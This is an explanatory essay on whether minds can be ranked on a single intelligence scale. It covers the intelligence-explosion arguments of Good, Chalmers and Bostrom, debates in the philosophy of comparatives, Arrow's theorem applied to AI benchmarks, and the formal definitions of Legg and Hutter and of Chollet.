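# Whether intelligence forms a single scale on which AI could rank above humans

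## What it means to rank minds on one scale

People who call artificial intelligence (AI) "smarter than humans" usually assume that very different minds, such as those of a mouse, a physicist and a computer program, can all be placed on one line from less to more intelligent. This assumption is the linear model of intelligence. The idea is much older than computers. Medieval scholars placed every creature on a great chain of being that led up to God. Much current thinking about AI relies on the linear model, including proposals for how companies should limit the technology. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether the line exists.

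### The claim, from 1965 to 2026

The statistician I. J. Good wrote the best-known early version of the argument in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument premise by premise and labelled three levels on the scale. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

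The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a wide public, described the scale in a 2015 talk. *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015) quotes the talk at length. In his account, AI starts at zero, reaches the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, and reaches the level of a chimpanzee after many more. It then reaches the level of a "village idiot" and, without stopping at human level, passes the leading theoretical physicist Ed Witten a few moments later.

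By late 2026 some people were claiming that AI already ranked above humans. According to the Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, told an energy conference that AI was mostly not as smart as "our smartest scientist" in January but "now it's mostly smarter than them". In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (2026), the programmer George Hotz, who blogs as geohot, reached a similar conclusion from experience. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 often wrote better small blocks of code than Hotz would have, Google's Gemini Neon wrote better low-level code for graphics chips, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, directing a group of other models, built a faster server. This is strong evidence about programming from someone well placed to judge it, but it concerns three feats by three different systems. It supports the claim in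 the title only if programming can represent intelligence as a whole and the three systems can be treated as one mind called "AI".

The idea of a single scale also underlies a policy proposal. Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman have proposed that the companies building AI jointly cap its intelligence and raise the cap in steps, taking each step only once safeguards are in place, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

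### What the linear model adds

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) rejects the linear model of intelligence, which holds that all intelligent beings can be placed, at least roughly, on a one-dimensional scale. "Linear" refers to this ordering of minds, not to the speed of progress. An intelligence explosion is a steep curve, but if minds have no linear order, intelligence can't be the quantity on its vertical axis.

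The familiar stages of AI progress are points on this scale: "narrow" AI that does one job, then artificial general intelligence at about the human level, then superintelligence. AI that starts below humans on the scale and ends above them has to pass the human level, though it need not have a human mix of strengths when it does. Without a single scale, "human level" is not a particular point, and there may be no moment at which AI passes it.

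Calling one intelligence "superior" to another seems to require a single scale. Someone can call a program superior at chess or arithmetic without having a general scale in mind. But calling it superior in intelligence, without qualification, implies that it ranks higher in some overall comparison, and a single scale is the obvious way to make that comparison.

Rejecting the linear model of intelligence does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Chalmers restates the explosion argument without any general notion of intelligence, using two specific capacities. Systems with more of the first, which he labels G, are proportionately better at building systems with more G. His example is programming ability. The second, H, is some capacity people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning, that rises when G rises far enough. If people can build systems with more G than they have themselves,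 then G explodes and H rises with it, unless something intervenes. Which capacities rise together is a factual question, and Chalmers notes that the answer for humans need not hold for machines.

### Orders, dominance and weights

In a total order, one of any two items ranks above the other or the two are level. People's heights work this way. A partial order leaves some pairs unranked. Ancestry is an example, since a grandmother ranks above her granddaughter but neither of two cousins ranks above the other.

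The difference matters as soon as minds have more than one ability. Take three imaginary minds with scores on two abilities.

| | First ability | Second ability | Average, equal weights | Average, second ability counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.67 |
| Mind B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Mind C | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 |

One mind dominates another if it is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more. Suppose minds A and B both dominate C, but A is better than B at one ability and worse at another. A and B then both rank above C, but neither ranks above the other, so dominance by itself yields only a partial order.

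Ranking A against B requires an aggregation rule, which combines scores or rankings on several abilities into one overall ranking. An average with equal weights puts A ahead, 6.5 to 6. If the second ability counts double, B leads by 6 to 5.67. B overtakes A once the second ability carries more than 60% of the weight. Judging each mind by its weaker ability also puts B ahead, 6 to 4, while multiplying the two scores gives a tie at 36, and C comes last under all of these rules.

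The famous statements differ more than they seem to. Good's machine surpasses *all* the intellectual activities of any human, which is a claim of dominance and needs no single scale. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, requires performance far above the human level in "virtually all domains of interest". That is dominance with exceptions, and somebody has to judge that the exceptions don't matter. The line from mouse to Witten is a still stronger claim, since it ranks every mind, including pairs where each is better than the other at something. Bostrom's own book has examples of such pairs: bats interpret sonar better than people do, and calculators are better at arithmetic.

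Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any rule for combining scores on different cognitive tasks into a single measure of intelligence will be arbitrary. They imagine a Model X that lists every type of cognitive task, assigns each a weight and a score, and combines the scores with a formula, perhaps one that heavily penalizes very poor performance on anything important. Model X might give some system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

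This seems right about pairs like A and B, but it still leaves C at the bottom, and it is weaker wherever the plausible rules agree. If every defensible weight for the second ability lay between 30% and 55%, A would beat B under all of them without dominating B. Bostrom may have had something like this in mind when he wrote in 2014 that AI was far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric". Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure of narrowness. Defenders of the linear model promise only a rough ranking, so they can rely on the verdicts that all reasonable rules share. But pairs on which reasonable rules disagree would then have no rank, and the order would again be partial. How much this weakens the linear model depends on how many such pairs there are, and on whether humans and current AI systems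 are one of them.

The number of such pairs depends on how many abilities count and how strongly they correlate. If two minds had independent random scores, with no ties, one would dominate the other half the time on two abilities but only once in 512 times on ten. If minds that were strong in one ability were reliably strong in all the others, dominance would be common and the choice of weights would hardly matter. People's scores on different mental tests do correlate, which psychologists summarise with a general factor, g. It is a separate question whether abilities correlate in a similar way across mice, people and programs.

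### How much a scale can tell

Even a total order may carry very little information. Someone who sorts days into cold, mild and hot, for example, is using an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. Celsius is an interval scale, which also makes differences meaningful, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is just the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. Kelvin starts from a true zero, the lowest possible temperature, so it is a ratio scale, on which "twice as much" makes sense.

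The claim that AI is smarter than humans requires only an ordinal scale. Chalmers's definition of AI++ compares the gap between machine and human with the gap between human and mouse, which requires at least an interval scale. He needs a ratio scale when he imagines a machine 10% more intelligent than its maker, or suggests that superintelligence might mean 100 times human intelligence.

Chalmers writes that if the explosion argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Suppose successive machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each machine scores exactly one unit above the last, so the ranking is unchanged but the gains no longer grow. Chalmers therefore admits only measures that fit people's intuitive sense of intelligence well enough.

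But people's intuitions about spacing differ. By 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, was showing audiences much the same line as Bostrom's, with the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end. In Read the Sequences' *My Childhood Role Model*, he recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought Einstein should be "way off on the right". They agreed on the order but disagreed about the distances, which have no meaning on a merely ordinal scale.

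Yudkowsky puts Einstein next to the village idiot on the scale because their brains have the same parts and nearly the same design, whereas a chimpanzee's differs far more. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* measures performance and finds the human range wide. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion, and chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800. In one sitting of the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. Similar design need not mean similar performance. The fastest runners cover 100 metres in half the time mediocre runners take, even though their bodies have nearly the same design.

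Both sides could be right, because similarity of brain design, years of engineering and performance on a task are different quantities. The chess ratings have real intervals, since a given gap in points predicts about the same share of wins anywhere on the list, but they measure only skill at chess. AI Impacts concedes that no measure of minds is meaningful across all possible kinds.

The ranking of A and B also depends on the type of scale. Averaging their scores assumes that a point on one ability is worth a fixed amount of the other. If scores on the first ability show only order, then 5, 6 and 9 give the same information as 5, 6 and 7. But replacing A's 9 with 7 lowers its equally weighted average from 6.5 to 5.5, which puts A below B's 6 even though neither mind's abilities have changed.

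### What the ranking would be a ranking of

A scale also needs something to measure, and three working definitions of intelligence are in common use. The psychologist Edwin Boring, in a 1923 article titled *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, defined intelligence as what the tests test. This definition has content because Boring started from the observation that people who take a second, different test differ from one another in roughly the way they did on the first. Chilson and Schwitzgebel follow a tradition, common in AI research, that treats intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in many environments. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its experience and what it knew at the start. Rankings can differ depending on the definition. For example, a program with a vast store of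 solved problems might achieve many goals and still need far more practice than a child to learn an unfamiliar game.

"AI is superior to humans" therefore combines several claims that a person could accept or deny separately. The first is that minds fall into an order more complete than the patchy one that dominance provides. The second is that AI ranks above people in that order, which depends on evidence about particular systems and particular people. (AI could also come out ahead without a general scale, by dominating humans as Good's machine would.) The third is that a higher rank carries moral weight. The arithmetic of A, B and C doesn't establish whose interests count for more. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that if intelligence matters morally only because it tends to accompany something else, such as the capacity to feel, then an AI built very differently from an animal might have one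 without the other.

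## What the comparative "more intelligent than" commits a speaker to

Ordinary language may rank the many pairs of minds that dominance leaves unranked. English comparatives follow rules that hold for any adjective. For example, if Ann is more intelligent than Ben, and Ben is more intelligent than Cal, then Ann is more intelligent than Cal, and a listener can see this without a theory of intelligence. If the rules also require that any two minds be comparable, then people who call one mind more intelligent than another have already accepted that minds fall on a single scale.

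In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue that the rules do require this. Their principle, Comparability, is that for any adjective F, if each of two things is at least as F as itself, then either one is more F than the other or they are equally F. Together with the rule about Ann, Ben and Cal, this puts all such things into a total order, with ties allowed.

The phrase "at least as F as itself" excludes things the adjective doesn't apply to. The Eiffel Tower is neither taller nor shorter than the square root of two, but this isn't a counterexample, because the square root of two isn't at least as tall as itself. The adjective must also have the same meaning throughout. A seminar and Fifth Avenue are both long, but one is long in time and the other in space, so neither has to be at least as long as the other.

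Someone who doubts that AI and people belong in one ranking could deny that either condition is met. They could hold that a chatbot can't have intelligence, just as a number can't have height, or that "intelligent" means one thing when said of people and another when said of programs. Comparability would then imply nothing about people and programs, but the doubter couldn't call AI *less* intelligent than people either.

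Comparability also concerns only order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reserves "incommensurable" for items that lack a cardinal scale, such as an interval or ratio scale, and uses "incomparable" for pairs with no positive relation, such as "better than", between them. Minds could all be comparable and still be incommensurable, so Comparability doesn't give "twice as intelligent" a meaning.

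### Whether any two minds must compare

The principle looks false in cases like one that the philosopher Hans Kamp described in 1975. Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems. People treat both abilities as signs of cleverness but have no agreed way to weigh them against each other. Kamp concluded that, until somebody decides how to weigh them, neither "Smith is cleverer than Jones" nor "Jones is cleverer than Smith" is true.

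Against such cases, Dorr and colleagues point to inferences that seem valid. If a program is not as intelligent as a physicist, it seems to follow that the physicist is more intelligent than the program. But if the two were incomparable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. Relations that can fail to hold in either direction between two things don't support this kind of inference. For example, a carburettor is not part of a computer, but it doesn't follow that the computer is part of the carburettor.

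An opponent could answer that people use comparatives only when they assume the two things are comparable, which would make the inference safe in practice. Dorr and colleagues test this with "if" clauses, which normally preserve such assumptions. Someone who says "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down" still assumes that Ryan has a Ferrari. Suppose that Taylor's paper is better written than Kyle's but less accurate. A speaker can acceptably say "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A-minus" and doesn't seem to be assuming that the two papers are comparable overall.

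Their other main argument starts from the best-known case for incomparability. A career as a clarinettist seems neither better nor worse than a career as a lawyer. If the clarinettist's salary rises by ten dollars, the music career gets slightly better but still doesn't seem better than the legal one. So the original careers can't have been equally good, since any improvement would then have made the music career better. If neither was better and they weren't equal, they must have been incomparable.

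Dorr and colleagues apply this reasoning all the way up the pay scale, so that for any two clarinet careers ten dollars apart, some legal career should be incomparable with both. But somewhere on the scale, clarinet careers go from not good to good. Suppose a legal career is incomparable with the two clarinet careers on either side of that point. If the legal career is good, it is better than the clarinet career that isn't. If it is not good, the good clarinet career is better than it. Either way, the legal career is comparable with one of the two, which contradicts the supposition.

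This argument depends on Strong Monotonicity, the rule that if x is F and y is not F, then x is more F than y. Applied to intelligence, it means that an intelligent mind is more intelligent than one that isn't intelligent, which is hard to deny. An opponent could accept the rule and insist that the two members of an incomparable pair are always either both intelligent or both not intelligent. But people also draw lines between "very intelligent" and merely "intelligent", and between the most intelligent and the rest. The same rule applies at each of those lines, so each one further limits which pairs could be incomparable.

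*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) answers the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility that some things are incomparable in value. An example shows that giving up Strong Monotonicity is at least coherent. Suppose a mind counts as intelligent if it scores 5 or more on both memory and reasoning, and ranks above another mind only if it dominates that mind. Then a mind with scores of 6 and 5 is intelligent and a mind with scores of 9 and 4 is not, but neither dominates the other, so the first isn't more intelligent than the second. This involves no contradiction, but it sounds wrong, and anyone who accepts it needs to explain why nearly every speaker would reject it.

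Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, takes a position between the two. She denies that things of value are ever incomparable but argues that they can compare in more ways than people usually suppose. Two things might be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Dorr and colleagues count this as rejecting their principle, since neither item is at least as good as the other. If a person and a program were on a par in intelligence, they would be comparable but couldn't be ordered on a single scale.

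Dorr and colleagues think that the apparent gaps are cases of vagueness. When people say that a man with thinning hair isn't bald but isn't *not* bald either, they mean that he isn't definitely bald and isn't definitely not bald. In the same way, "neither is cleverer, and they aren't equally clever" may mean only that none of the three options definitely holds, which is compatible with one of them holding. As evidence, Dorr and colleagues note that their opponents often hedge at the crucial point. Kamp, for example, wrote that the answer about Smith and Jones is "perhaps not clear".

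Chang has objected that hard comparisons feel different from borderline cases. Anyone may decide arbitrarily whether the man with thinning hair counts as bald, but two people who disagree about a hard comparison seem to have a real disagreement that an arbitrary decision wouldn't settle. Dorr and colleagues respond with a sequence that alternates between music and law careers. The careers within each profession steadily improve, yet each career in the sequence seems neither better nor worse than the next. Nobody wants to name the step at which the careers become good, even though there must be one, and this is typical of vagueness. The example shows that hard comparisons involve vagueness, but it is less clear that vagueness explains everything that makes them hard.

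### A word with several dimensions

If "more intelligent than" is vague, there should be an explanation of why, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden offer one in *Multidimensional Adjectives*. An adjective is multidimensional if whether it applies depends on several underlying factors. For example, whether one athlete is more athletic than another might depend on speed, agility and endurance.

On D'Ambrosio and Hedden's account, the context of a conversation determines which dimensions count. Each dimension orders the people or things under discussion, and an aggregation rule combines those orderings, or the numbers that represent them, into one overall ordering. The context excludes some rules as unreasonable, and the remaining rules, of which there may be many, are admissible. A comparison is determinately true if it is true under every admissible rule, determinately false if it is false under every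 one, and otherwise neither.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden's framework separates vagueness from incompleteness. A comparative is vague when there is more than one admissible rule, and incomplete when the rules produce orderings with gaps. The order of the earlier minds A and B, for example, depends on the weight of the second ability. If the admissible rules are weighted averages on either side of the tipping point, then it is determinately true that one of the two minds is at least as intelligent as the other, but it isn't determinate which. The framework allows a comparative to be complete or incomplete, though D'Ambrosio and Hedden are sympathetic to completeness and suspect that most apparent gaps are vagueness.

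A series of small changes makes their suspicion plausible. Imagine a person with excellent reasoning and an ordinary memory, and a thousand programs that all reason slightly worse than the person. The programs' memories improve in tiny steps, from terrible in the first to superb in the last. The first program is clearly not as intelligent as the person and the last may well be, but no single step seems enough to make the difference. Blurred boundaries like this are a standard sign that a word is vague.

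Linguists have not settled how people combine the dimensions of intelligence. The linguist Galit Sassoon has proposed that people call someone intelligent if they meet a certain standard on enough dimensions, and compare two people by counting how many standards each meets. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that two people could meet the same standards even though one was better on every dimension. Counting would wrongly make them equally intelligent.

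D'Ambrosio and Hedden observe that someone with extremely high verbal intelligence is unlikely to have extremely poor spatial reasoning, so it might not matter if the rule behind the word "intelligent" didn't cover such a person. But a program could easily have that profile, and a rule that people developed for one another might not cover it. D'Ambrosio and Hedden also note that the weights might depend on what is being compared. Agility, for example, could count for less in the athleticism of horses than in that of basketball players. If memory likewise counted for less in programs than in people, a program and a person with the same scores wouldn't necessarily be equally intelligent.

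### Why combining abilities is hard

A natural way to avoid choosing weights is to call one mind more intelligent than another when it ranks higher on most abilities. Suppose three minds, X, Y and Z, have these ranks.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | X | Y | Z |
| Reasoning | Y | Z | X |
| Social skill | Z | X | Y |

Suppose "more intelligent than" means better on at least two of memory, reasoning and social skill. If X beats Y on memory and social skill, Y beats Z on memory and reasoning, and Z beats X on reasoning and social skill, then X ranks above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. This ranking is circular, so it can't form a single scale. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same problem in voting in 1785.

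Averaging the ranks avoids the circle, since all three minds average 2 and tie. But suppose a fourth mind, W, is added that comes second on memory and last on the other two abilities. X's ranks are still 1, 3 and 2, which add up to 6, while Y's and Z's now add up to 7 each. X now leads, although the abilities of X, Y and Z haven't changed.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no cleverer rule of this kind can solve the problem. Suppose there are at least three minds and at least two abilities, and that the only information available is the order of the minds on each ability. Then no rule can meet all of these conditions:

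- It gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Its result is always a total order, with ties allowed and no circles.
- If one mind ranks above another on every ability, it ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two minds depends only on how those two rank on each ability, and not on any third mind.
- No single ability always decides the overall order whenever two minds differ on it.

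Majority rule fails the second condition, and averaging the ranks fails the fourth. If all the conditions governed the word "intelligent", talk of overall intelligence would be incoherent. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find such incoherence implausible for most words of this kind, because people use them successfully all the time. They therefore look for a condition to drop.

A speaker could give up on a total order and rank one mind above another only when it dominates the other. This rule is consistent, but it leaves many pairs of minds unranked, which D'Ambrosio and Hedden call "rampant incompleteness". Mathematicians have shown that only this rule meets a certain set of further conditions, and that only majority rule meets another set, but both sets require every ability to count the same. Equal weight makes sense for voters, who have a claim to equal treatment, but abilities such as memory and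 reasoning have no such claim.

They find it more promising to use more information than the order of scores on each ability. If the scores have meaningful intervals, and a gap on one ability can be compared with a gap on another, then a weighted sum meets the remaining conditions. If every ability has a true zero and no negative scores, a speaker can instead raise each score to a power that reflects the ability's importance and multiply the results. Changing the unit for one ability then leaves the overall order unchanged. Both methods produce a total order, but neither determines which of the infinitely many possible weights or powers to use, so escaping Arrow's theorem this way brings back the vagueness.

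Another response is to hope that the troublesome combinations of rankings don't come up. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) checked whether they do in AI benchmarks, using results for 23 older language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. The data included accuracy and measures of efficiency, such as the time a model took and the length of its output. In formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had the shortest output, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. This is the pattern of X, Y and Z, since a majority of the three measures puts GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4.

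Gordienko and colleagues found circles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 23 models make 1,771 possible trios and a subject counts if just one trio forms a circle. Average ranks were also unstable. In world history, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 models reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5, and similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

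They also identified three patterns that guarantee a majority ranking without circles. The easiest to picture is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the minds can be lined up so that, on each measure, one mind is best and the others get steadily worse the further they are from it in either direction. With three minds, this means that one of them never comes last. The rankings of X, Y and Z are not single-peaked, because each mind comes last on some measure. If the order on social skill were Z, Y, X instead, Y would never come last, and the majority would rank Y first, Z second and X third.

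Each test paired a set of models with three to six measures, and in 1,426 of 3,486 tests, about 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject. So Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out every attempt to rank AI models, and whether an attempt works depends partly on which models and measures it includes. But speed and brevity are closer to running costs than to mental abilities, and all 23 models were language models. The result therefore doesn't show whether rankings of people, animals and programs together on memory, reasoning and social skill would be single-peaked as often.

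### Whether every formula has an equally good rival

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any formula for intelligence has a rival that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. Their argument is only partly about the weights. Putting a number on success at many goals in many environments requires first sorting the goals and environments into types, and they see no natural way to do that.

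The sorting can matter as much as the weights. A test that gives equal weight to memory and reasoning makes reasoning worth half the total. If the designer splits reasoning into deduction, planning and analogy and still weights every item equally, it becomes worth three quarters. Vision is also hard to sort. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, so leaving vision out would exclude a large part of what minds do. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that vision and solving verbal puzzles belong to a single ability.

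Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that most lists of tasks favour what humans happen to be good at. People learn languages easily but struggle with abstract logic. They can't detect electrical fields in water, talk to dolphins by echolocation or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect any attempt to draw up a neutral list of tasks with neutral weights either to fail or to produce several very different but equally defensible scales.

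This is a strong argument against treating a precise intelligence score as a discovery. But in D'Ambrosio and Hedden's terms, the rival formulas are all admissible rules, and a comparison that holds under all of them is still determinately true.

The clearest examples are pairs in which one mind dominates the other, meaning that it scores at least as well on every ability and better on at least one. The dominant mind has the higher weighted total under any set of positive weights, because every ability adds at least as much to its total as to the other's, and at least one adds more. The same goes for more complicated formulas, including ones that heavily penalise serious weaknesses, provided that a better score on any ability always raises the total. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of value*, defend the corresponding principle for value, which they call Strong Pareto, against recent counterexamples.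 Under this principle, a thing that is better than another on one dimension and no worse on the rest is better overall.

The lack of a correct set of weights doesn't by itself rule out a machine that is more intelligent than any human. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, for example, would dominate people, meaning that it would rank above them under every weighting of intellectual activities. But dominance depends on which tasks are listed, and adding a single task at which the other mind does better ends it. If the list includes every goal in every environment, echolocation alone stops people from dominating dolphins, and perhaps no complex mind dominates any other. Someone who relies on dominance doesn't have to choose weights but still has to defend a list of tasks. Testing can show which tasks AI already does better than people.

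The other reply comes from *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues that takes arguments against superhuman AI and replaces intelligence with size. Container ships are obviously larger than people, but one of the parody's arguments is that it makes no sense to call a machine larger than a human, because size has many dimensions, such as height, weight and volume. If an argument needs only the premise that a quality has many dimensions and no single correct weighting, it would also make ships and people incomparable in size, so something must be wrong with it.

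The parody doesn't show that intelligence is like size in other ways. The ship is an easy case because it is larger than the sailor on every dimension. Size is harder to judge when its dimensions give different rankings, as when one city has more people and another covers more land. For solid objects, the dimensions are often closely linked. If a builder doubles an object's length, width and height and uses the same material, its volume and weight both increase eightfold. Geometry doesn't link memory to social skill, so only tests on actual minds can establish how closely the two are related.

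## Definitions that turn intelligence into a single number

If a definition of intelligence specified which tasks count and how much weight each one gets, minds could be ranked by calculation. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried this in 2007 with a formula for how well a system achieves goals in general, and François Chollet did in 2019 with a formula for how efficiently a system learns. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a much simpler number, based on how well a model predicts text.

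### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) formalize the idea that intelligence is an agent's capacity to achieve goals in many environments. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a dog or a program. An environment is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a game of chess. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

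An agent's universal intelligence is the reward it can expect in each possible environment, added up so that simple environments count for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
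- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with an 11-bit program has a weight of 1/2,048.

Complexity in this sense is the length of the shortest program that produces something, which has little to do with the thing's size. A string of a trillion zeros is simple because a short program can print zeros in a loop, while a long random string is complex because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. Because total reward is capped, Legg and Hutter don't have to decide how much a reward today is worth compared with one next year. Each environment's own schedule of rewards settles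 that.

The environments need unequal weights, because infinitely many equal positive weights would add up to an infinite total. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, but its next number is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong.

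The formula puts simple programs in a plausible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher, and one with a longer memory or some planning scores higher still. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ranks below the agent with the table because it can only play chess, a fairly complex environment that the formula gives little weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, ranks at the top. Nobody could build it, because its calculations are impossible to carry out.

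Legg and Hutter wrote that their measure allows comparisons between agents "on a single scale", but they couldn't say where people belong on it. They wondered whether people might score lower than some learning algorithms, because the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. No program can calculate the complexity term $K$ for every environment, so a tester could only estimate an agent's score by trying it in a sample of environments. The closest thing to a working version is the C-Test, developed by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, which uses a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. Test-takers find the next letter in sequences such as "a, d, g, j" (the answer is m). People who took it got reasonable-looking results, but it tests only the ability to spot patterns, not the ability to act in an environment.

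### The choice of reference machine

Someone has to choose the weights, which is a harder problem than calculating the score. The weights matter so much because every method of learning or searching does equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weights, as David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s with their "no free lunch" theorems.

Suppose, for example, that an environment shows an agent two digits, each 0 or 1, and gives a reward of 1 for guessing the third correctly. One agent, the Repeater, always guesses that the third digit will match the second. Another, the Alternator, always guesses that it will differ. Each is right for four of the eight possible sequences, so they get the same score if all sequences are weighted equally.

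Weighting by simplicity breaks the tie, but the length of the shortest program depends on which computer runs it. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine. Suppose that on machine P the sequences 000 and 111 have 2-bit programs and the other six have 5-bit programs. On machine Q, 010 and 101 have the 2-bit programs instead.

| | Equal weights | Weights from machine P | Weights from machine Q |
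|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.125 |
| Alternator | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5625 |

The Repeater is far more intelligent on machine P and far less intelligent on machine Q. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other with a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to the shortest program. This hardly matters for most uses of complexity, but in Legg and Hutter's formula each extra bit halves a weight, so a 100-bit translator could change that weight by a factor of more than 10^30.

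Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine can change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent a computer could run, however stupid, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. For example, suppose an agent always takes the same action. The reference machine can be chosen so that its shortest programs describe worlds where any other action permanently ends all reward. Those worlds get nearly all the weight, so the agent scores close to the maximum.

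They also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards one action for ever and never rewards the other. Dominance therefore cannot rank any two agents that behave differently, so the whole ranking depends on the weights.

A defender of universal intelligence can dismiss the rigged machine as absurd and argue that only simple machines should count, but calling one machine simpler than another requires a measure of complexity, which in turn requires a reference machine. Legg and Hutter cite a 2006 attempt to identify the simplest machines without this circularity, and concede that nobody has found an elegant solution.

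The reply still has some force. Legg and Hutter found that switching between natural reference machines didn't change the ranking of their simple agents much. If those machines are the admissible rules, in D'Ambrosio and Hedden's sense, it is probably determinate that the agent with the table ranks above the random one. But nobody has estimated the scores of a person and a large language model on even one natural machine, let alone all of them.

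### Skill and what it costs

Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't account for how an agent acquired its skills. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that this is a mistake, because developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could use only a fraction of the game's characters, and ordinary players soon found ways to beat it once the public could play against it. A person who reached the same level after a few thousand hours would have learned the game far more efficiently.

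Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. In a simplified version of the formula, a system's score on a task is the task's difficulty divided by the sum of the system's prior knowledge and experience. Difficulty here means how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Suppose two systems reach the same level at a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both started with prior knowledge of 0.1. If one needed 0.1 of experience and the other needed 0.5, the first scores 3 and the second 1.

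The overall score is an average over a chosen set of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. He doesn't think any scope is right for all minds, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorems and partly because human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through many points on a map. When psychologists asked for the *longest* route instead, people did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. The two problems are mathematically similar, but only finding a short route resembles anything people have needed to do.

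Chollet's definition gives a ranking only once somebody has chosen a scope of tasks, and he chose a human one. This is reasonable for anyone who wants AI that learns the kinds of things people learn, but it doesn't provide a single scale for ranking people, bats and programs.

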